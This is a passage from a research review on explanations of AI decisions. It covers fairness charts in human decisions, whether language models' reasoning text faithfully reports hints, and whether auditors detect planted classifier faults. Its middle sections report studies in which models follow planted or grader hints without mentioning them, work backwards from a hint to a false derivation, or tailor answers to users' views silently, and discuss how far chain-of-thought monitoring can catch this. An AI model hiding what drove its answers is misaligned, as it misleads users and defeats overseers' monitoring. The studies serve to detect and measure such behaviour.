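In a more recent experiment, reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to grant or deny parole in three rounds, in varying order. In one round they decided alone, and in another they had an AI recommendation. In another they had the recommendation and, beside each decision, a chart showing the model's overall racial bias and how much each feature contributed to it. The researchers simulated the AI, making half of its recommendations right and half wrong, and generated the bias charts at random.

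For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates, and between decisions about men and women. Both gaps were smallest with the bias chart, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made people fairer. However, the rounds had different numbers of decisions, and chance alone produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. The last column below gives the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, about the participants' accuracy in every round.

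| Round | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| Recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

Chance could therefore explain the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues found no significant effect of the unequal numbers in a simulation they ran beforehand, but that is hard to reconcile with the close match in the table. They also report that 45% of parole refusals were correct without AI, compared with 63% with the bias chart. That result is more encouraging, although overall accuracy did not change and some people may have refused parole only a few times in the shortest round.

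### What readers already believe

In the loan experiment, a visible gender bar lowered the fairness rating because most people object to a lender that uses gender. Not every reader shares such objections. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to rate predictions of whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend. Half rated predictions from a model trained on the original data, and half rated predictions from a model trained on data the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias.

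Each person saw one of four styles of explanation:

- the weight of every feature in the model
- statistics on how often past defendants with each characteristic had reoffended
- a counterfactual explanation, listing any single change that would reverse the prediction
- the outcomes of identical or similar past defendants

The weights and the statistics describe the model or its data as a whole, while the counterfactuals and similar cases concern one defendant. The researchers included some defendants for whom a change of race alone would reverse the original model's prediction. Participants rated the predictions for these defendants as less fair than others, and the difference was larger when the explanation concerned one defendant.

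Counterfactuals produced the clearest reaction because they showed explicitly that the prediction would have been different for a defendant of another race. But they lowered fairness ratings only among participants who already thought using race was unfair. The participants who considered it fair or were neutral, about a third of the total, did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. Participants who generally trusted machine learning rated the predictions as even fairer when they saw an explanation of the whole model.

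The finding about counterfactuals is tentative. Each combination of model and explanation style had only about 20 participants, and the pattern became significant only after the researchers added participants' beliefs to the analysis and removed terms that made no difference.

The experiment also shows that counterfactuals may rarely reveal this kind of bias. Race affected every prediction of the original model, but changing race reversed the outcome for only 23 of about 1,000 test cases, all of them borderline. For the other cases, a list of single changes that reverse the prediction would not mention race. The experiment deliberately included far more of the borderline cases than a reader would normally see.

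### Accurate details about a discriminatory model

A display can also reassure people with information that is true but irrelevant to fairness. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with an extreme case, a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. In a dataset of law graduates, predicting a pass for everybody would be right for 94.8% of the candidates, so the model's accuracy of 93.7% is less impressive than it sounds.

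The 83 participants judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note saying that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the system. Another group also saw accuracy statistics. A group with the full display saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate's grades and other characteristics with everyone else's, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

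People with the full display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted the model more than the group with the least information did, and were more satisfied with the explanation than either other group. Both groups with more information rated the model as fairer across races, at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.9 in the group with the least information. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

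Everything on the screen was correct, but the researchers had chosen it to mislead. They showed every feature in the data, which suggested that the model used grades and test scores. For the similar candidates, they showed the real exam results instead of the model's predictions, because the predictions would have revealed that the model failed every Black man. They left out the feature importance scores, which would have shown that the model used only race and gender.

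Of the 28 people who saw the least information, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender in their written answers. That was a higher share than in the groups that saw more, though nobody in any group correctly described how the model worked. The experiment cannot show whether the amount of information or a particular item caused the effect, because the full display added several things at once. Choosing a display by satisfaction ratings would again have meant choosing one where a smaller share of people mentioned the problem.

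### Similar cases or feature scores

Most of these experiments used explanations that score or highlight features. Showing similar past cases may work better because people can compare them with the recommendation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied this with 26 people, most of whom had used machine learning tools often. Participants guessed either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what job a biography described. They first answered alone, then saw the same cases again with the model's prediction and an explanation, while thinking aloud.

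For half of these cases, the explanation was a set of LIME scores. For the other half, it was two similar people from the training data, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer. The model was right in 10 of the 16 cases. LIME scores did not improve people's decisions and increased overreliance, which means following the model when it is wrong. The similar examples reduced overreliance, and people did better with them than either they or the model did alone.

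The recordings suggest that people overruled the model when they had a strong view of the answer, when the explanation relied on something they thought irrelevant, or when they saw a sign that the model could not handle the case. Highlighted words seemed to make it harder for people to form their own view, and one participant said the highlights made people "think less". Explanations that showed similar cases left the original text unmarked, so people could read it first. They could also show that the model had been wrong about a similar person. Copying the true answer of the most similar person would have been right only 60% to 63% of the time, so participants must have done more than copy it.

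A larger experiment did not confirm the advantage. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, gave 274 people advice either alone or with feature scores, similar cases or both. No style of explanation improved reliance compared with advice alone. People shown similar cases relied more on wrong advice, even though the cases seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

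Casolin and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the conflict. Chen and colleagues had their participants think aloud, which may have led them to study the cases more carefully than people normally would. The participants in the smaller study also had unusual technical experience.

The larger experiment measured reliance by recording a first answer before the advice and a final answer after it. Without the first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether someone adopted the model's mistake or would have made it anyway. Two measures use these answers:

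reliance on good advice = wrong first answers changed after correct advice / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

resistance to bad advice = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

A useful explanation should raise at least one of these two measures without lowering the other. An explanation that only makes people defer to the system more raises the first and lowers the second. In the biography and loan experiments, people gave only one answer for each case, so the results show how groups differed but not which individuals changed their minds.

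### When explanations help

The best case for explanations comes from tasks where they make a recommendation easier to check. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the consequences of getting it wrong. If an explanation is hard to follow and a mistake matters little, it is reasonable to accept the recommendation without checking it. In the studies, explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people engaged with them more when accuracy earned a higher reward. Explanations therefore do not inevitably cause overreliance.

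Other favourable results are more limited:

- Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Lai and Tan (2019) in which explanations greatly improved people's ability to detect deception. They caution that accuracy can rise in such experiments simply because people follow an accurate model more often.
- Casolin and colleagues cite an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which feature explanations made people more likely to switch from a wrong answer to correct advice. The explanations made no significant difference to whether people resisted wrong advice.
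- They also cite an image classification study by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people identify incorrect advice, while feature scores had no significant effect.

These are exceptions. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, a 2022 meta-analysis found that explanations brought no significant gain in accuracy in most experiments.

The biography experiment fits well with the idea that the effort of checking a prediction affects how people use explanations. Highlighted pronouns make it easy to see that a model uses gender, and people reacted to that. But the highlights don't help a reader work out whether the woman in the biography is a professor.

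## Explanations written in words by language models

Feature scores, highlights and similar cases leave readers to put the reasons into words, but a language model can write them out. How much its explanations reveal depends partly on when the model wrote them and what they describe.

A language model writes its reasoning text before its answer. A model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm might first write that the third side is 13 cm, then add the three sides to get 30 cm. The model generates each word from all the text so far, so the line about 13 cm can affect the answer, but it may not.

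A justification comes after the answer, so it cannot have affected it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced the activity inside the network and found that the model combined a calculation with something like a memorised table of rough sums, such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying, but did not mention the table.

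A language model can also put another tool's scores into words, for example by turning a SHAP chart into a paragraph. The text then describes a calculation about a model other than the one that wrote it.

Chatbot users see the answer and any justification it contains, but the developer decides whether they also see the reasoning text. Users can read it in models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo-Think, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied two such models in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* and left out Claude and ChatGPT because they lacked direct access to those models' reasoning. If a product shows a summary of the reasoning instead, the summary may omit reasons that the full text contains.

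### Turning SHAP scores into sentences

*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a software package that sends SHAP scores to ChatGPT and asks for an explanation suited to the reader. The request includes a table of scores, a picture of the chart and any feature descriptions the developer has supplied. If the developer has supplied no descriptions, the package tells ChatGPT to interpret the feature names itself. ChatGPT can recognise "MedInc" as median income, but if it misinterpreted a name, the explanation would misstate what the score refers to, even if the score was correct.

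In early trials, ChatGPT sometimes confused two symbols on the chart, one for the average prediction and one for the prediction being explained. A patient reading the result could mistake the average risk for their own. The package now defines both symbols in every request.

A less obvious problem appears in the package's sample output for a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. The chart ranks the tests by their average influence on the predictions. ChatGPT's text adds that high levels of ALT, a liver enzyme, suggest liver cell damage. This is general medical knowledge, but a reader could easily take it as a description of the model. The chart doesn't show whether high or low levels raise the predicted risk, and its bars could be just as long if the model had learned to treat low levels as the warning sign.

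Users rated the explanations with text as easier to understand than charts alone. Dwiyanti and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They measured how well users felt they understood, but did not test whether users could predict the model's output or spot a mistake in the narration.

### Hints that the reasoning text leaves out

Reasoning text is a better candidate for an explanation because it can help produce the answer. Many researchers treat it as one. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on reasoning text and estimated that 217 relied on the text as an account of what the model being studied computed.

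Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption by arranging the multiple-choice options in their prompts' example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed reasoning for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the experiment as a test of the simple view that the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. That view is wrong if a change to the prompt alters the answer but not the relevant reasoning.

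Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length. Its researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and measured

mention rate = hint-changed answers whose reasoning text mentions the hint / all hint-changed answers

When a hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of its written explanations and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not necessarily complete.

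Newer results vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which the answer changed to the hinted wrong option. A language model judged that the reasoning openly depended on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size predicted its rate poorly. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and consulted other judges only when it found none, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

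| Hint | Single judge | Phrase search, then judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. A phrase search counts any mention of an expert's opinion, whereas Young asked the judge whether the reasoning relied on it. A model can mention the professor and then present its answer as if it had worked it out independently. A reader would then know that the hint was there, but not that it decided the answer.

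DeepSeek-R1 had a mention rate of 74.8% in this test, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the difference. A single mention rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the judging rule. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed for other reasons, in which case the model had no influence from the hint to report.

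People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning text and the answer separately for words associated with each hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where the model chose the hinted answer, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In 32.4% they appeared in both, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The 55.4% figure may be too high, because the search terms include ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long reasoning text than in a short answer.

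Hints in a test question are also easier to notice than much of what influences a model in practice. A model that works as a user's assistant may pick up the user's opinions from emails or notes. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions about topics such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They put evidence of the user's leanings in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. When answers matched those leanings, they measured how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

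All 15 models stated this 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the information came through a tool. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's view. Instructing the models to name every source and describe its effect did not reliably help. On a related measure, the instruction narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models and widened it for four.

Some answers may have matched the user's leanings by chance. Each question had two sides, and answers matched those leanings only 43% to 58% of the time in the four conditions. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model had no firm position without the information, which reduces but does not remove this problem.

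### Incomplete or unfaithful

Critics of hint tests object that an explanation can leave something out and still be faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any explanation in ordinary language must compress what happens in a network, so a missing hint may show only that the text is incomplete. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. A text that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful by that definition.

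Zaman and Srivastava ran other tests on reasoning texts that had failed the hint test. In one, replacing the whole text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning text even when the text never mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a related approach, which inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether they carry through to what the model writes next.

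These tests show that the text often affects the model's answer, but a reader also needs to know what else affected it. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument, and the argument then leads it to the hinted answer. The text would pass the three-dots test, but the reader wouldn't learn why the argument was one-sided.

In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava generated many texts for each question to see whether any mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. With hints in metadata or visual markers, generating more texts made little difference. The professor-hint result suggests that some omissions are due to chance. An auditor who can run a model repeatedly could detect some of these omissions, but a user normally sees only one text.

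Some reasoning texts contain false steps as well as omissions. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit. This is more than an omission, because the derivation presents the steps in the wrong causal order.

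### Tasks that need written working

A stronger defence of reasoning text applies to tasks that a model cannot do without it. A language model runs its network once for each word or part of a word it writes, and one run allows only a limited amount of calculation. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them, so a reader can find those results in the text.

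METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this idea with mathematics questions that the models could not answer unaided. METR, which evaluates AI models, added clues to the questions. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required the model to solve a puzzle or do arithmetic first. The models could not use some of the clues without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with those clues, the researchers found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out.

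This result depends on counting either of those as enough. METR illustrates the rule with an invented text about the clue "7 + 8 * 2". The text attributes the multiplication to a dream, but then works out 16 and then 23. It passes because it shows the steps, even though it gives a false source for them. When METR required the text to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

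The weaker standard may be enough to catch a model using forbidden information. METR gave the reasoning and answers to another language model, which recognised 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that did not. Someone who wants to know the reason for a decision needs more, because a made-up source would mislead them. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

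Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested the idea on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used science questions that each model could normally answer and planted a wrong answer, either directly or as the result of a calculation. To allow for chance, they subtracted the rate at which the model chose that answer without any hint:

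excess unmentioned use = rate of following the hint without mentioning it − rate of choosing the same answer with no hint

With simple hints, this excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints that required a calculation, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, although it received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed the complex hints, but it almost always mentioned them in its reasoning.

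The fall has two possible explanations, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. A model may be unable to use a complex hint without writing out its reasoning, or it may be less likely to follow a hint that it has to work through in writing. Models also differ in which tasks they need written reasoning for, so a task that forces one model to show its working may not force a more capable one to do so. Written reasoning greatly improved most models' accuracy at multiplying large numbers, but it added at most 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8.

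Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often mentioned complex hints that they could have worked out silently. This is encouraging, but the task did not force the models to mention them, and the researchers warn that further training could make them stop.

The defence is weakest for the kinds of bias discussed in the previous section. A model can detect that an applicant is a woman or attended a women's college without writing out its reasoning, so either fact could influence its answer without showing up in the text.

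### Finding the sentences that mattered

Even if all the important steps are in the reasoning text, readers may not be able to tell which ones they are. Levy and colleagues tested this by deleting one earlier sentence, leaving everything else in place, and having the model write a later sentence again. In symbols, sentence c affects sentence t if

M(question, all sentences before t) ≠ M(question, the same sentences without c)

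where M is the sentence the model writes next and ≠ means that the two versions differ in meaning. The researchers switched off random sampling, so that only the deletion could cause a change. A second language model rated how similar the two versions were, and they kept only the clear cases. They left out the sentence immediately before t, because the model would simply write it again.

They applied the test to reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school arithmetic problems, and made 50 multiple-choice questions from the results. Each question marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which affected the target sentence. Participants also saw how the target sentence would begin if the one that affected it were missing.

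In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options are:

| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | A remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | A suggestion to start by understanding the components |

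The correct answer is C. Without it, the model starts the next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". C sounds like filler, but it seems to have led the model to list the facts one by one. B looks like the natural choice because it contains the number in the target sentence, but deleting it changes nothing of substance, presumably because the 60 metres are also in the original problem.

The 80 participants, all with university degrees and English as their first language, scored an average of 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Participants who had a technical background or were familiar with reasoning text did no better than others, and spending longer on a question did not help.

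Agreement among participants was also a poor guide to the correct answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was correct 40% of the time. Levy and colleagues report 42% in their abstract but 40% in their results section. The lower figure must be right, since it corresponds to 10 of the 25 questions and no whole number of questions gives 42%.

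The 29% average combines two very different scores. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance. They could partly follow DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but Qwen's tended to lead them to wrong options. The study tested only two models, so it is unclear which result is more typical. It also used simple arithmetic, which may differ from the tasks for which people most want explanations.

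The definition of dependence also matters. A deletion test gives no credit to information that appears twice, because the model can still get it from the other copy. In a question about sheep, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's. Most people chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many, but a later sentence repeats that fact, so deleting the first one made no difference. Those participants had correctly identified a fact the calculation needs, even though the model didn't need that particular sentence. They might have scored better under a definition that splits credit between repeated statements, as Shapley values do.

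The low scores therefore show that readers are poor at predicting what would change if a sentence were missing. Readers may still understand the arithmetic in these texts and notice a planted clue. Deleting a step and checking what changes is a better way to find out whether it influenced the model than judging by reading.

### Errors, tone and trust

Readers can also use reasoning text to check whether an argument is sound, whether or not the text matches the model's computation. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 800 people do this. Each person saw one image, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning texts intact and edited others to remove a necessary step, add a contradiction or add an invented detail. They also varied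 whether the wording was hedged, neutral or confident.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

| Reasoning text | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
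| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and invented details, even though each person read only one text and had no practice. They were much worse at noticing a missing step. Some may have reasonably thought the step too obvious to need stating.

Readers of a flawed text who missed the error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for texts with no planted error. Those who reported an error gave 1.99. Noticing an error may have lowered their trust, but people who already disliked the verdict may also have looked harder for mistakes. The researchers did not assign people to notice errors, so the comparison cannot separate these possibilities.

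Park and colleagues assigned the tone at random. The share of people who reported an error was 50.4% with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Trust hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively. They conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. However, the average for the flawed texts alone would be about 58%, so these lower percentages appear to include the texts without planted errors. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct reports. The effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that a drop in false alarms does not fully explain it.

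Missing steps are also the error readers are most likely to see. When Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify errors in unedited reasoning from six models that handle images and text, omissions were the most common type.

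## What explanation tools reveal to auditors of classifiers

Some auditors test a specific suspicion, for example that a cancer model relies on pen marks on the X-rays, or that a credit model relies on applicants' postcodes. Others have to look for faults without knowing what might be wrong with the model. Most published successes of explanation tools concern faults that the researchers already knew or suspected, so they are weak evidence that the tools can find unsuspected ones.

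### Models with planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied both tasks by deliberately planting faults in models. One model sorts X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development. The researchers added a hospital tag to the training images for one stage, so that the model could learn to use the tag instead of the bones. In other versions, the false signal was a pair of stripes or a blurred background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

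To check that a model had really picked up the fault, they took images that it had assigned to other classes and added the signal:

spurious score = images that switch to the signal's class / all images that received the signal

They called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heat maps from four gradient methods. The second was TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The third ranks the training images by their estimated influence on the model's error for one test image.

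Heat maps can show a signal that the auditor already knows about. The researchers compared each faulty model's heat map for tagged hand X-rays with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, guided backpropagation scored 0.81 and the other methods scored 0.65 to 0.67. For the blurred background, no method scored above 0.21. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it did not detect the blur.

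An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps then give no clear warning, though their figures are less decisive. For three of the four methods, the faulty and normal models' maps of untagged hand X-rays had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. The maps therefore differed, but an auditor with only one model has no normal version to compare it with.

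The other tools depend even more on the auditor's guess. When the researchers gave TCAV only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, its scores did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models. They also tried a version that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur. With ranked training images, the auditor has to pick a test image with a tag and then notice that the top-ranked training images have one too.

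### Reviewers with and without a warning

In the second part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told some of them about possible false signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Display | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
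|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools worked for people without a warning.

That conclusion sets a high bar because it requires people to reject the faulty model outright. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or TCAV scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. These explanations seem to have made reviewers more hesitant, which could be useful if it leads to further tests. With ranked training images, ratings did not differ between the two models. A warning alone did not help either, since people who received one without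 an explanation rated the faulty model above the normal one.

Only 51 of these participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject, so professional auditors might do better. But most of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues tested also missed planted faults.

### Highlights on marks that a model ignores

Adebayo and colleagues advise auditors who use heat maps to confirm a suspected signal to choose images that contain the signal and to produce the maps for the class associated with it. Even then, a highlighted tag does not prove that the model relies on it. On tagged hand X-rays, heat maps for models that did not rely on the tag had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map for a model that did. TCAV was less prone to such false alarms.

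In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one set of models on images in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful clue. For a second set, half of each class had the watermark, which made it useless. They trained a third set on images without watermarks. They then measured how much importance each of five attribution methods gave to the watermarked area compared with the whole image.

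All five methods highlighted the watermark for all three sets of models. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, as some did in the randomisation tests described earlier.

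The models did differ in accuracy, which Clark and colleagues measured with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other. The models that had learned the clue scored 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks, but 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. The models trained on balanced watermarks scored 0.89 on both. Changing the test data therefore exposed a fault that could not be distinguished from harmless behaviour in the heat maps.

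### Differences that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that explanations contain more evidence of unknown faults than Adebayo and colleagues found. They first criticise the similarity measures. In a test with artificial heat maps, the measure for known signals gave a perfect map 1.00 and pure noise 0.97. Similarity scores for heat maps, concepts and training images also use different units, so an auditor cannot use them to compare the tools.

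They replaced similarity with a prediction task. For each false signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a classifier that tells the two kinds apart, and tested it on explanations from the other 60 models:

divergence score = explanations assigned to the correct kind of model / all test explanations

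A score of 50% means the classifier does no better than chance. The table gives the range of scores across three false signals: a small square, a stripe and random noise.

| Explanation | First shape dataset | Second shape dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the second dataset, the classifier could identify a faulty model almost perfectly from heat maps of images that had no false signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person.

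The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. The divergence score shows whether an explanation contains a detectable trace of the fault, while the study of 200 people tested whether reviewers notice a fault and act on it. The classifier also learned from 70 models with exactly the fault it later had to detect, an advantage that no auditor of an unknown fault would have. The fault was unknown only in the sense that it might be absent from the image. The paper's main experiments do not show whether a classifier trained on stripes would recognise a model that relies on a tag.

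Newer methods try to use such traces without examples of the fault. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) examines classifiers that take both an image and a text, and flags predictions that depend on one of the two much more than the model's predictions usually do. It flagged every prediction based on a planted image marker and 73.8% of those based on a planted line of text, with no false alarms among the normal cases it tested. Each test group had only 10 or 15 cases before filtering. This approach would probably miss a shortcut that the model uses all the time, because the shortcut would be part of its usual pattern.

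*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares the image regions that influence a model's predictions with those that influence two other models, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute. This lets auditors compare models across a whole dataset instead of inspecting single images, but they must first choose the attribute.

### Scores that track unfair predictions

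When an auditor suspects that a model uses a particular attribute, a tool can help find the predictions most affected. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this on models that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They measured unfairness by swapping the words for one social group with those for another:

unfairness = | p(original comment) − average p(comment with another group's words) |

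Here p is the probability that the model gives to the label it chose for the original comment. The researchers calculated the correlation, over many comments, between this unfairness and the score that each explanation method gave to the group words. They also asked six people to audit 48 predictions on comments that mention race. The six saw the explanations and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias and how easy each explanation was to interpret.

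The table compares six methods on race. BERT and Qwen3-4B are the two language models in the main experiments. "Size only" means the method ignores whether a word counted for or against the label.

| Method | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Correlation, human ratings | Ease of interpretation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size only | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 2.92 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 2.78 |
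| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| Gradient × Input, size only | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 3.18 |
| Gradient × Input, signed | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 2.44 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 2.52 |

Occlusion records how the output changes when a word is removed, and the unfairness measure records how it changes when the same word is replaced, so it is unsurprising that the two agree. Occlusion, the best explanation method for BERT in this case, is close to a direct test of unfairness.

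Methods that passed the usual tests of faithfulness were not reliably better at finding bias. The method DecompX did best on BERT in two tests that mask words, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Attention did much worse in those tests but had a correlation of 0.62. The masking tests cover all the words in a comment, while an auditor of racial bias cares about only a few of them.

Even a modest correlation can help auditors decide which cases to check first. Wang and colleagues sorted 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions by a gradient score for the group words. In the top half, swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 in the bottom half. When they prompted Qwen3-4B to identify its own biased predictions, it flagged only 86, and swapping the group affected these less than the rest.

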